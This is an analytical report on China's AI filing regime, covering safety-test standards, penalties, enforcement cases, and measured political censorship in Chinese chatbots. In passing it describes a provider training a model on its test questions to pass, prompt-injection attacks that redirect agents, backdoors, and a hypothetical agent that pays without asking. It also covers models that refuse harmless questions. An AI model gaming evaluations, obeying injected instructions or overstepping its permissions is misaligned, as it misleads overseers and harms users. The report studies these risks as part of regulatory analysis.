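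A subsidy of this size gives companies a reason to file algorithms that hardly need filing. A company unsure whether its product meets the public-opinion trigger has little to lose by assuming that it does. A company with one complicated algorithm might also describe it as two. The registry would then grow without any increase in the number of AI products that people use, and Shenzhen would look more innovative than a city that offers no subsidy.

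There is no good estimate of the size of this effect. One million yuan is the maximum, and most companies may get less or nothing. Many of them have to file anyway, and app stores require proof of filing. A researcher could make a rough estimate by checking whether filings grew faster in Shenzhen after the subsidy began, relative to similar cities without one. Until someone does this, comparisons between cities warrant more caution than the national trend, which is too steep for subsidies to be a likely main cause.

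Local governments also treat the totals as a measure of success. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) announced that the city had 30 per cent of the country's filed models. It also reported 1.439 billion registered users for Beijing's leading models. That is more than the population of China, so many of these users must have accounts with several services or live abroad.

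Officials who compete for filings have a reason to help companies through the procedure, which may benefit companies that would otherwise wait months for an answer. But provincial offices also test the models, and the same incentive could make them lenient. The central CAC's second review limits what a lenient province can do.

Even without subsidies, the totals would be a poor measure of safety or influence. A chatbot with 200 million users counts as one filed service, as does a poetry generator with 200 users. Companies report their monthly user numbers to the CAC, but the published lists don't include them.

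### The British register

Under the United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies publish records of the algorithmic tools they use. The standard was voluntary when it began in 2021 and became mandatory for central government departments in February 2024. The public register had about 80 records by 2025. It covers the state's own tools, whereas China's filing system covers mainly companies. A British chatbot company therefore has nothing to file under the UK standard, and a Chinese police force that used a risk-scoring program internally would probably have nothing to file under China's system.

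Pi and colleagues compared the two systems. Each British record has a short summary for general readers and a longer part on the tool's purpose, workings and effects, and both are public. Visitors can search the records by organisation, function, region or stage of deployment, and sign up for emails about changes.

One record, published in 2022, describes a tool that Hampshire and Thames Valley police in England were developing to help officers judge the risk of further domestic abuse. A mistake by such a tool could leave a victim without protection. The record covers the tool's purpose and data sources and lists 46 risk factors. A charity that works with victims could review these factors and object to any that seemed irrelevant or unfair. The three kinds of popularity in Weibo's filing are not detailed enough for that kind of review.

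But the record had no impact assessment. The police promised one before deployment, but by 2025 they had neither added it nor updated the entry. The forces had put the tool on hold, which Pi and colleagues learned from an Amnesty International report. Someone who relied on the register alone would have thought the tool was still going to be deployed.

No British authority checks the records, and a department that fails to publish or update one faces no formal penalty. A House of Lords committee argued in 2022 that a reliable register would need regular reviews and a penalty for missing or incomplete entries. China's rules provide for both, since the CAC reviews filings and can keep a service off the market. A Chinese company that let its filing go out of date for three years would be breaking the rules, but the public would be unlikely to notice, because most of the changes would be in the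 unpublished part.

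## What must a model pass before its filing is accepted?

A public-facing generative model goes through two sets of tests. The company runs the first, using a national standard that sets sample sizes and pass marks. Officials or their contractors then test the model, but the CAC has not published what they ask it or what counts as a pass.

### From internal tests to a filing number

The company first runs its own tests. It compiles a list of forbidden keywords and several banks of test questions, checks samples of its training data, puts the questions to its model and grades the answers. It may hire an outside agency to do this, but people in the industry told Bit Wise that almost no company does (*China's GenAI Content Security Standard*).

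The results go to the provincial CAC office along with the test accounts. In 2024, Bit Wise found that sources disagreed about how this stage begins. Some thought that companies applied on their own initiative, and others that companies waited for the CAC to ask them after the algorithm filing. In Guangzhou, at least, the company starts the process.

Officials then log in and question the model. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced this work to other agencies, but Bit Wise could not find out which ones. Other sources claimed that provincial offices merely forwarded the documents to Beijing. All the insiders Bit Wise talked to agreed that forbidden content would matter most.

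If officials don't like the answers, the company changes the model and submits it again. It often does this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. One lawyer pointed out that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and retry. Some companies may repeat this process for a long time. A company receives its filing number only when both the provincial office and the central CAC are satisfied.

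### The national safety standard

The published standard for a company's own tests is GB/T 45654-2025, the national safety standard set out in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025, and its introduction mentions filing and registration among its intended uses. The standard is recommended, so missing one of its targets does not in itself break the law. But officials can hold back a filing, and Pi and colleagues regard the standard as the de facto benchmark for large models.

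Most of the tests refer to a list of 31 risks in five groups. The table gives the minimum number of keywords and test questions a company should prepare for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 100 | 50 |
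| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, leaking trade secrets | None | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, breach of privacy | None | 20 |
| Failings in services with higher safety needs, such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate answers, unhelpful answers | None | 20 |

The keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries in total, and the company should update it weekly. The main question bank needs at least 2,000 questions and monthly updates.

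The company also prepares two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions that the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each risk in the first two groups of the table. The other contains questions on sensitive subjects that the model should answer, which keeps a model from getting a good score by refusing to talk about China at all. These subjects include China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health.

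Chinese analysts call the rules' approach to training data "safe in, safe out", according to Bit Wise. A company must sample each source before collecting from it and again afterwards. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning that it falls under any risk in the first four groups, the company can't use that source. It must then filter all its data. In the final check, people examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96 per cent must be clean. Software examines at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 per cent of that must be clean.

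### A worked example

Suppose the Guangzhou company from the earlier example tests its text chatbot with the smallest samples the standard allows. These invented results show how it could fail twice before passing.

| Test | Sample | Pass mark | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% clean | 97% | 97% | 97% |
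| Training text, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% clean | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% clean | 93% | 92.5% | 92.8% |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% clean | 94.5% | 94% | 94.2% |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 288 (96%) | 283 (94.3%) | 286 (95.3%) |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 21 (7%) | 12 (4%) | 14 (4.7%) |
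| Result | | | Fail | Fail | Pass |

On the first attempt, the model refuses 21 questions that it should answer, perhaps including one about an ethnic minority's festivals. The limit is 15. The company retrains it to refuse less, but it then answers a few questions that it should refuse, two more than the limit. On the third attempt, it stays within both limits. The standard treats the model's output as compliant only if it meets every target.

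The third result might still not satisfy the provincial office. NetEase, a technology company, told developers that these offices often want more than the standard requires. According to Bit Wise, it advises companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000 and to show a refusal rate of at least 97 per cent, or 291 out of 300. NetEase has some reason to make the demands sound tough because it sells compliance services, but its advice fits what the lawyers said about repeated rounds of correction.

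The 90 per cent pass mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filtering, and allows one answer in ten to contain forbidden or harmful material. The company must also screen what users type, and the keyword list and classifiers should stop many of the bad answers from reaching users.

The 90 per cent is also an average over all the risks, with no separate pass mark for each. If a bank of 2,000 questions has 20 about endangering someone's health, a random draw of 1,000 will include about ten of them. A model that gave dangerous advice all ten times would lose one percentage point. It would lose the same for ten mildly unhelpful answers, because the standard gives no extra weight to more serious failures.

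With samples this small, a model can also pass by luck. One that would refuse 93 per cent of all the questions it should refuse would still reach the 95 per cent mark in about one sample in ten. The standard doesn't limit how many samples a company can draw before it reports a result. It also suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again, but doesn't require them to keep those questions out of the final test. A company could therefore train its model on the test questions, and officials would find out only if they asked different ones.

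### Which risks dominate the tests

The standard focuses mainly on political content and discrimination, its first two groups of risks. All the keywords it assigns to particular risks belong to these two groups, as do all the questions a model should refuse. The minimums for the main question bank add up to 1,130 questions, and these two groups account for 850 of them, or 75 per cent. Companies can divide the bank's other 870 questions as they like.

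Bit Wise concluded from the draft that political censorship was the standard's main concern. The final text supports this, with some qualification. The group on "socialist core values" gets twice as many keywords per risk as discrimination, and its first three risks are subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism. But the same group includes terrorism, violence and pornography, which companies in many other countries would also filter.

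The tests mostly consist of one question and one answer. Bit Wise noted that the draft required no red teaming, in which testers try to trick a model into misbehaving, for example by presenting a forbidden request as academic research. The final standard comes a little closer by suggesting a bank of risky questions for training, which should contain questions "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs". But this is only one of several measures a company may choose, and the pass marks do not depend on it.

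No test in the standard covers tool use, multi-step tasks or loss of control. Like the 2023 measures, the standard covers services that generate content, and its pass rates for models measure content or refusals. The flight-booking agent from the earlier example could pass every test as long as its messages were lawful and polite, and then pay twice. Nobody would have to check whether it stays within its permissions or stops when told to.

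Two requirements are relevant to agents. Companies must monitor inputs for injection attacks, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the material a model reads. These attacks are more dangerous for an agent, since a malicious web page might cause it to send money or reveal a password. Services used for sensitive purposes, including "automatic control", must also have protection suited to the risk. But for both requirements, the assessor only reviews documents, such as monitoring logs and technical plans, and nobody has to test the system by attacking it.

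### What changed from the 2024 version

The 2025 standard replaced *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003, a technical document published by TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards. The 2024 document already listed the same 31 risks and set the same minimum sizes for the keyword list and question banks, as well as the same pass marks. A company that had built its tests in 2024 could have kept most of them.

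In 2024 these numbers were in the main text, and the list of risks was in a "normative" appendix, which made it part of the requirements. The 2025 version puts both the list and the detailed test methods in appendices "for reference". Its main text keeps the 90 per cent pass mark for answers and the 5 per cent limit for data sources, but the refusal rates and the sizes of the question banks appear only in an appendix. A company therefore has some room to argue for a different method, if its provincial office is willing to consider one.

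The 2024 document told companies to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It included no tests for any of these. The 2025 standard omits this passage and no longer mentions loss of control, even as a general concern.

TC260-003 also required anyone building on another company's foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others adapt, to use one that had already been filed. Some readers took this as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama, but some Chinese lawyers thought a company could still file successfully if it fine-tuned such a model enough and showed that the result complied. The clause has since been removed, but officials have not necessarily become more lenient. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports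 that the CAC tends to review products more cautiously if they rely on foreign online services or infrastructure.

Some administrative demands have disappeared too. The standard no longer requires companies to assess their chip supply chain or have three responsible people sign their self-assessment. In 2024, companies had to act, for example by suspending the service, when a user entered illegal content three times in a row or five times in a day. They can now set their own threshold.

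Other parts of the standard are stricter or more detailed. Companies must regularly inspect their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Models that run on a phone or another device need a built-in filter and safety logs. The standard also describes how an assessor should check each requirement and when to declare it unmet. By contrast, TC260-003 let a company report that it met the requirements only in part, as long as it explained why.

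### Registration or licence?

Scholars disagree about whether this procedure amounts to licensing. Bit Wise quotes the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who said lawyers had observed that many AI companies only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), found that regulators had begun to treat registration "more like a licensing regime", withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe.

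The disagreement matters because something like a licence would let officials keep a model off the market, whether they object to its politics or, one day, to a dangerous ability. If companies only register, the state learns which models exist, but developers decide whether to launch them.

The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed in 2024 mostly support Sheehan. They described repeated rounds of testing, which go well beyond record-keeping. Bit Wise concluded that regulators get access to a product before launch and can block it if they are not satisfied. Sheehan commented on a draft of the article, so its support for his view is not entirely independent. But Pi and colleagues, who worked from official documents and registry data, also call the system "pre-market approval".

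Zhang's account may fit other parts of the system better, such as local registration. The procedures were also changing quickly in 2023 and 2024, and lawyers who had worked with different provinces or at different times could honestly have told her and Sheehan different things.

There is a good legal case for calling the process registration, because the 2022 rules give only a narrow ground for refusal and disguised licences are banned. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the consultations and tests outside the online system. But this argument is of little use to a company waiting for its filing number. Officials can ask for another round of changes instead of refusing the application, so the company may never receive a decision it could challenge.

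For a company with its own public chatbot, the generative AI filing is effectively a licence. Bit Wise suggested that the extra hurdle might lead some developers to focus on business customers, or to launch abroad while they waited for a decision in China. Companies would have little reason to do either if they only had to register their details before launching.

### Has the procedure become easier?

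According to one of Bit Wise's lawyers, by mid-2024 the CAC was struggling to keep up with filings and was considering sorting models by risk so that only the riskier ones would need the full procedure. It had already relaxed its security assessments for sending data abroad earlier that year, partly because it had too many applications. In August 2024 its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process for large models and reduce the cost to companies.

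The main relief since then has come from the rapid growth of local registration. Whether a company can register instead of completing the full filing depends on whose model it uses, not directly on how much harm its product could do. A poetry generator with its own small model may need the full filing, while an app that gives an already filed model access to users' calendars and email might only have to register.

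Companies that file their own models have seen less relief. The pass marks did not change between 2024 and 2025. Even Beijing's reduced average wait of two months is longer than the thirty working days in the 2022 rules. Officials certainly process more filings than they did up to August 2024, when the total was only 190. They may have more staff, better tools or lower expectations, but it is impossible to tell which from the totals.

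The failure rate would be a better measure, but it is not public. In May 2024 the technology news outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models, of which about 45 per cent had been filed, according to Bit Wise. The other 55 per cent had not necessarily failed, because academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305, and some of them may never have planned to offer their models to the public.

### Can officials check what they receive?

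The best-known evidence on the CAC's expertise is a Wall Street Journal report of a meeting with ByteDance, the owner of Douyin and TikTok, at which officials showed little understanding of the technical details of algorithms. ByteDance's staff had to explain them with "a mix of metaphors and simplified language". In December 2022, Sheehan and Du cited the meeting as a sign that the CAC might lack the technical staff to understand the filings it was collecting.

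The story is at least four years old and is about one meeting. Sheehan and Du themselves expected the CAC to learn, as it had with social media, where its early efforts had also looked clumsy. By 2024, Sheehan thought the regulators had evolved along with the registry.

A chatbot's answers are also easier to check than a recommendation algorithm. An official can see that a chatbot has praised terrorism just by reading its answer, but needs to know something about Douyin's model and data to understand why the app shows a video to one person and not another.

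The number of answers officials would have to check seems manageable. The smallest tests in the standard that require people to check answers use 1,600 questions in total. If officials repeated them for each of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October 2026, they would read 212,800 answers. At a minute each, this would take about 3,500 hours, or roughly two months for ten people working full time. Repeated rounds, images and video would add a lot to this, but contractors and software could do some of the work. Officials may also read far fewer answers.

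Training data is much harder to check. The company holds the data, draws the sample and reports the result. Under the standard, an assessor verifies much of the rest by reviewing records, such as licences for open-source datasets and contracts for commercial ones. Several lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing data and protecting intellectual property were difficult to enforce. L-Squared, an anonymous technology worker in Beijing cited by Bit Wise, argued that companies could use data that breaks the rules and conceal it. A test account would reveal this only if the data visibly affected the answers.

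Pi and colleagues are uncertain whether the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions. They couldn't observe officials at work, so their doubt comes from the amount of material rather than from known failures. The tests are hard to judge for the same reason. The published standard covers the company's part, but outsiders can't tell how long an official spends with a model.

The CAC can at least draw on experts elsewhere. The standard's drafters, as listed by the State Administration for Market Regulation, include the national computer emergency response centre, a research institute of the public security ministry and several leading universities. They also include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, so some of the companies that have to pass the tests helped to write them. These companies know better than most officials what a model can do, but they also have an interest in pass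 marks they can reach.

In July 2026, one of the drafters, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began recruiting companies and experts to build a new safety benchmark. The centre, an institute under the industry ministry, considers current frameworks inadequate for complex safety needs, according to Chen (2026) in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. Its benchmark will also cover 31 risks in five categories, but will add stress tests and jailbreak attacks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. This could fill the gap in red teaming if the CAC decides to use the benchmark for filings.

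The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, already runs more varied evaluations. ChinAI's newsletter article *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* mentions tests of coding models, AI smartphones and agents, so Chinese testers are starting to examine more than a model's answers. The agent test may measure how well agents do security work rather than how safely they book flights or handle email, because it is in a category about using AI to improve security. CAICT has anonymised most of its reported results. Companies take part voluntarily and can get a filing number without doing so.

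## What happens after a service is filed, or if it never files?

A company with a filing number must keep its file up to date and answer to its local CAC office. One that never files risks a warning, a fine or removal from the app stores. The cases the authorities have published since November 2025 give some idea of which failures they notice.

### Which changes must a company report?

Pi and colleagues found that providers of large models also have ten working days to report a change. Guangzhou's guide mentions this duty and the duty to cancel a filing after closure, but doesn't define what counts as a change.

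The duty therefore depends on what was in the file. The table applies this duty to changes the Guangzhou company from the earlier example might make to its flight-booking agent. The answers are interpretations of the forms, not official guidance.

| Change | Where it would appear in the file | Does the company have to report it? |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Version number, security assessment | Probably |
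| New tool, such as payment | Description of the product's functions | Probably, if the old description no longer fits |
| New database for the model to search | Perhaps under data sources | Unclear |
| New system prompt | No visible field | Probably not |
| More users | Monthly active users | Yes, if officials read the rule literally |

Officials can hardly apply the last row as written, because user numbers change every month and every company would be reporting all year round. They must have some way of deciding which changes are important, but they haven't published it.

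The most awkward case is the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model before the user types anything. Suppose the booking agent's prompt tells it to ask the user before paying. If the company deletes that instruction, the agent may start paying without asking, even though the model, the tools and the description "books flights" stay the same.

The closest practical advice addresses a different question, whether an application needs the full generative AI filing or only local registration. AppInChina, a company that helps foreign developers publish apps in China, advises in *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* that new prompts and workflows do not necessarily require a full filing if the underlying filed model is unchanged. The guide says that a database the model searches needs closer analysis, and it recommends asking the local CAC office. If officials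 treat updates the same way, a company could rewrite its agent's instructions without telling anyone.

Even when a company clearly has to report a change, the public may be using the changed service before the regulator hears about it. If the Guangzhou company adds a payment tool on a Monday, it has until the Monday two weeks later to tell the regulator. The first version of its chatbot had to satisfy officials before launch, but neither the 2022 rules nor Guangzhou's guide requires officials to test later versions before people use them.

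In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded a change to one of the 1,245 filed services and did not say what had changed. Chinese developers update their models much more often than that, so either companies report few changes or the CAC publishes few of them.

Companies and officials also deal with each other informally. Guangzhou's guide gives a phone number that companies can call with questions about large-model filing. During a national campaign in 2026, Zhejiang's CAC office held individual compliance consultations with important platforms, and Guangdong's called them to regular meetings, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). Officials also pressed the companies behind four leading chatbots, Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie, to check their own services and get better at blocking material harmful to children, according to Yangcheng Pai's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条*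 (2026). Such requests can change how a chatbot behaves without changing its filing.

### What are the penalties?

The written penalties for breaking the filing rules are light. The 2022 rules contain the most specific penalties, and the later rules mostly refer to other laws.

| Breach | Legal text | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to file or to report a change | 2022 rules, Article 31 | Warning, public criticism and an order to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the case is serious, suspension of "information updates" and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
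| Filing by deception | 2022 rules, Article 33 | Loss of the filing, a warning and public criticism. In serious cases, the same suspension and fine |
| Failing to cancel after closure | 2022 rules, Article 33 | The authorities cancel the filing themselves |
| Breaking the generative AI measures | 2023 measures, Article 21 | Penalties under other laws. If none apply, a warning, public criticism and an order to correct, then suspension of the service |

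The highest fine is 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. Shenzhen may pay a company ten times as much for filing one algorithm. Suspending information updates makes sense for a news feed, which can stop posting new items, but it is unclear what that would mean for a chatbot.

The penalty for deception covers companies that conceal relevant facts or submit false materials. It would cover a company that gave officials a cautious model to test and released a different one to the public. It would not obviously cover a company that filed honestly and then changed its agent six months later without reporting it, though that company would have broken the duty to report changes if the duty covered that change.

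The Cybersecurity Law, as amended from 1 January 2026, allows larger fines. The amendment raised the maximum to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious failures to protect networks or deal with banned content. A chatbot that spread such content widely could therefore cost its provider far more than a missing filing, for which the law sets no separate fine. The amendment also added an article on AI that calls for support for innovation and stronger safety supervision, but The Legal 500 finds no detailed duties for companies in it.

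Pi and colleagues also say that the people responsible could face criminal liability in extreme cases. For most companies, though, the worst realistic outcome is probably that the service goes offline. A start-up could pay $14,000 and carry on, but it could not survive long without users.

### App stores

App stores do part of the regulator's checking. Besides verifying filings, they must refuse or remove apps that break the deep synthesis rules. Since September 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) have also required stores to ask whether a new app generates content and, if so, check how the developer labels that content.

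App stores began to act before the generative AI measures took effect. On 31 July 2023, a leading app store operator removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services, according to Xie and Zhao. It told the developers they lacked the permits needed to operate in China. By 2026 Huawei had added a special review of filings and labels for generative AI apps, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo also retest samples of apps already listed in their stores.

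This gives the filing number commercial value, because a company without one loses the easiest way to reach people's phones. But a store mainly controls what users install. A chatbot's model usually runs on the company's own servers, so the company can replace the model, rewrite its prompt or connect it to a new tool without sending the store a new version of the app. The stores might catch some of these changes through the samples, depending on what they test.

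Websites and mini-programs, which are small apps that run inside a larger one such as WeChat, don't go through the app stores. Several of the published cases involve such services, perhaps because the stores had already stopped similar apps.

### The 2026 campaign

In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against what it calls "AI application chaos". Its first targets included failure to file or register a model, weak content filters, missing labels and data poisoning (planting misleading material where AI systems will learn from it or find it). The CAC also opened a channel for public complaints.

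In July the CAC announced that the first phase had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. That was almost nine times the number of services on the generative AI lists at the end of June, so most of the products can't have been listed separately. The CAC gave no breakdown, but some were probably unfiled chatbots, and others may have been agents that users had made on a larger platform, which could add thousands to the count.

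Local offices found these products in different ways. Beijing's office combined platforms' own checks with routine patrols, technical screening and leads from elsewhere. Guangdong's used technical patrols, human reviewers and company visits, while Jiangsu's invited complaints about five kinds of violation. Zhejiang's had companies frequently repeat old test questions to see whether a problem had come back. These regression tests are the closest thing in the campaign to rechecking a model after launch, but neither the questions nor the results are public.

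The second phase mainly targeted uses of AI such as faking disasters or impersonating celebrities. It removed 5.61 million pieces of content and dealt with more than 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Yangcheng Pai gives 5.61 million as the total for the whole campaign, which can't be right because the first phase alone removed more than 6 million pieces.

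Many of the largest enforcement figures are about people who post AI content, not companies that provide AI. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) reports that the authorities penalised 13,421 accounts in February 2026, mostly over fabricated stories, impersonation and other unlabelled AI material. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), published in May, reports that 98,000 accounts were removed. Neither figure is evidence that the authorities had checked any AI services.

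### Published cases against AI services

The table below starts in November 2025, when the Shanghai office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) announced that it had used the 2023 generative AI measures to penalise websites for the first time. It leaves out cases against people who only posted AI content. The cases from that month come from *China TMT*, a newsletter by the law firm Bird & Bird. The case against ByteDance comes from Reuters and from TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026). The last two cases come from a list the CAC published on 15 September 2026. Local offices also issue their own notices, so there are probably more cases.

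| Date | Service | Breach | Sanction | How officials found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 54 apps in Shanghai | Unlawful use of generative AI, with no details | App stores removed them | Not published |
| November 2025 | 3 websites in Shanghai | Refusing to correct problems | Penalties under the 2023 measures | Possibly repeat inspections |
| November 2025 | 5 websites in Shanghai | Problems such as no security assessment or ghostwriting academic papers | No penalty for a first offence, but they had to remove the functions | Not published |
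| November 2025 | A batch of mobile apps | Missing visible or hidden labels | Summonses, orders to correct, removal | Not published |
| April 2026 | ByteDance's Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng AI | Ineffective labelling | Summonses, orders to correct, warnings, penalties for those responsible | Not published |
| July 2026 | More than 14,000 AI products | Unfiled models, weak filters, missing labels and other problems | Various, including removal | Complaints, patrols, technical screening, platforms' own checks |
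| September 2026 | Several platforms hosting AI agents | Sexual content and other material harmful to children | Warnings, fines, removal or closure for those that refused to correct it | Not published |
| September 2026 | A WeChat mini-program from Sichuan | No labels and no security assessment | Taken offline | Inspection by officials |
| September 2026 | 2 websites of a company in Jiangsu | No security assessment | Warning, order to correct, action against those responsible | Inspection by officials |

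The paperwork cases are mostly about the security assessment. For the Jiangsu company, the CAC cited the 2023 measures and the 2018 regulation on security assessments. Regulators may focus on the assessment because they have to cite a rule when they punish a company, and the separate generative AI filing grew out of practice.

The Jiangsu websites were "API relay stations", which pass a user's question to other companies' models and return the answer. HexCode (2026), in *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases*, reads the case as a warning to companies that leave compliance to whoever trained the model. The case is a little puzzling because an application that calls a filed model can normally register without submitting a security assessment report. Perhaps some of the models were unfiled, or officials thought a service offering many models was too different from an ordinary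 application. HexCode is careful not to conclude that every product using another company's model needs an assessment.

Shanghai's office was fairly lenient. It advised the five first-time offenders on how to file instead of penalising them, and the three websites it did penalise had refused to correct their problems. A company that responds to its first warning may therefore avoid a penalty, which makes it tempting to launch first and file later. The office also checked that 26 websites it had earlier told to remove functions had not restored them.

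Missing labels are easier to prove, because an official can make a picture with an app, download it and check for them. Since September 2025, AI-generated content has needed a visible label and often a hidden one in the file's metadata. The mini-program in Sichuan had neither, and it also let users export content without a visible label.

The ByteDance case is more informative because the company is large and experienced. It is one of the most frequent filers in the algorithm registry, so it knew how to file. Jianying is the Chinese version of the video editor CapCut, Maoxiang lets people chat with AI characters, and Jimeng AI makes images and videos. All three products probably had filings, although the news reports do not mention any. If so, filing did not ensure that they followed a simple rule about their output. The CAC gave no details of the penalties, so it is hard to judge how seriously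 it took the breach.

The only cases that specifically mention agents are among those about harmful output. The authorities punished platforms after finding sexual material in the agents' cover pictures, profiles and generated conversations. These agents were probably chat characters created by users, which the Chinese word for agent, *zhinengti* (智能体), also covers. None of the cases in the table involves an agent that spent someone's money, deleted a file or exceeded its permissions.

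### Has anyone been punished for departing from a filing?

None of these national examples from the CAC involves a service that behaved differently from what its provider had filed, and none mentions the penalty for filing by deception. A local office may have published a case of either kind.

The government expected filings to help with enforcement. In a 2021 policy document quoted by Pi and colleagues, it called for severe punishment of violations that officials discover through filing and related work. Yet in the few cases where the authorities explained how they had found a problem, they mentioned inspections, complaints and technical screening, but not comparing a live service with its file.

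Filed services may not all behave as their filings describe. Officials often don't need to compare a service with its filing. If an app produces an unlabelled picture, they can cite the labelling rules and use the picture as evidence, whatever the company wrote in its self-assessment. ByteDance may have promised in its filings to label everything, in which case its products did not do what the filings said. Outsiders can't check, because those documents are secret.

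It can also be hard to prove that a service has departed from its filing. Suppose the Guangzhou company's file describes a service that "helps users book travel". An agent that pays for a flight without asking would fit that description. To show a breach, an official would need a more precise statement in the file, such as that the agent always asks before spending money. Companies have some reason to keep their descriptions vague, since a precise promise is easier to break.

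The lack of published cases is therefore weak evidence about how often services depart from their filings. But companies have seen others lose an app over missing labels or a missing assessment, and they have no comparable public example of a company punished because its filing was out of date. So a company deciding whether to report a new tool may reasonably think the risk of keeping quiet is small.

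It may be wrong, because officials can act in private. Guangdong's office dealt with problems in several apps by contacting the companies one by one, and the public notice does not name them. If an official called the Guangzhou company about an agent that had begun to pay without asking, and the company fixed it that week, there would probably be no published case, so the authorities may have given many such warnings or none.

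## Do filed models behave differently once deployed?

Chinese models clearly behave differently from foreign ones on political subjects. It is much harder to show that filing causes this, because Chinese services would have to keep out forbidden content even without a filing system. Recent tests have found serious weaknesses in models from leading Chinese developers on other risks, such as helping hackers or obeying instructions planted in an email.

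### What would count as evidence?

The best evidence would be a change in one model's behaviour around the time its company filed it. Researchers could put 100 sensitive questions to the Guangzhou company's chatbot shortly before its filing and again shortly afterwards, and test a rival chatbot that filed years ago at the same times. If the Guangzhou chatbot's refusals rise from 20 to 60 while the rival's stay at 55, filing probably explains most of the 40-point rise. If the rival's refusals also rise, from 55 to 85, something else, perhaps a new campaign, has probably affected both, and filing may explain only about 10 points.

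Outsiders can seldom run this test because the public isn't supposed to have access to a chatbot before it is filed. They might be able to if the developer launches it abroad or sells it to business customers while waiting for a filing number.

Researchers could also compare a company's hosted service, which runs on its own servers, with the open-weight version of the same model. Any difference would show what the company adds to the service, but not why the company adds it. Researchers could also compare filed Chinese models with unfiled ones, but many unfiled models are academic projects or products for businesses, so they differ from public chatbots in other ways too.

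Several other causes could produce the same behaviour as filing. Chinese text on the internet has been censored for decades, so models trained on it may lack some facts. The content rules apply to a service whether or not it has filed. Developers may also avoid politics by choice, since one embarrassing answer could put them out of business. Filing may well strengthen this caution, which would make the causes even harder to separate.

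### Refusals and wrong answers about politics

For *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions covered events that censors had suppressed on social media, subjects of Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. For most models, they asked each question in 100 separate conversations. They wrote the questions in June 2023, before the CAC issued its generative AI measures, so they can't have tailored the questions to the filing tests.

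| Model | Year tested | Questions in Chinese that it refused |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |
| Five models from OpenAI and the Llama family | 2023 and 2025 | 0–2.8% |

The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, and some of those answers were false. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. A user who didn't already know about Liu might not spot the error.

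Some refusals had little to do with politics. DeepSeek would not give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

Pan and Xu tested some of the rival explanations. The Chinese models refused less often in English than in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models, which suggests that Chinese training text isn't the whole cause. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on the 30 least sensitive questions. If the cause were weaker models or different commercial aims, the Chinese models should have done badly on those questions too.

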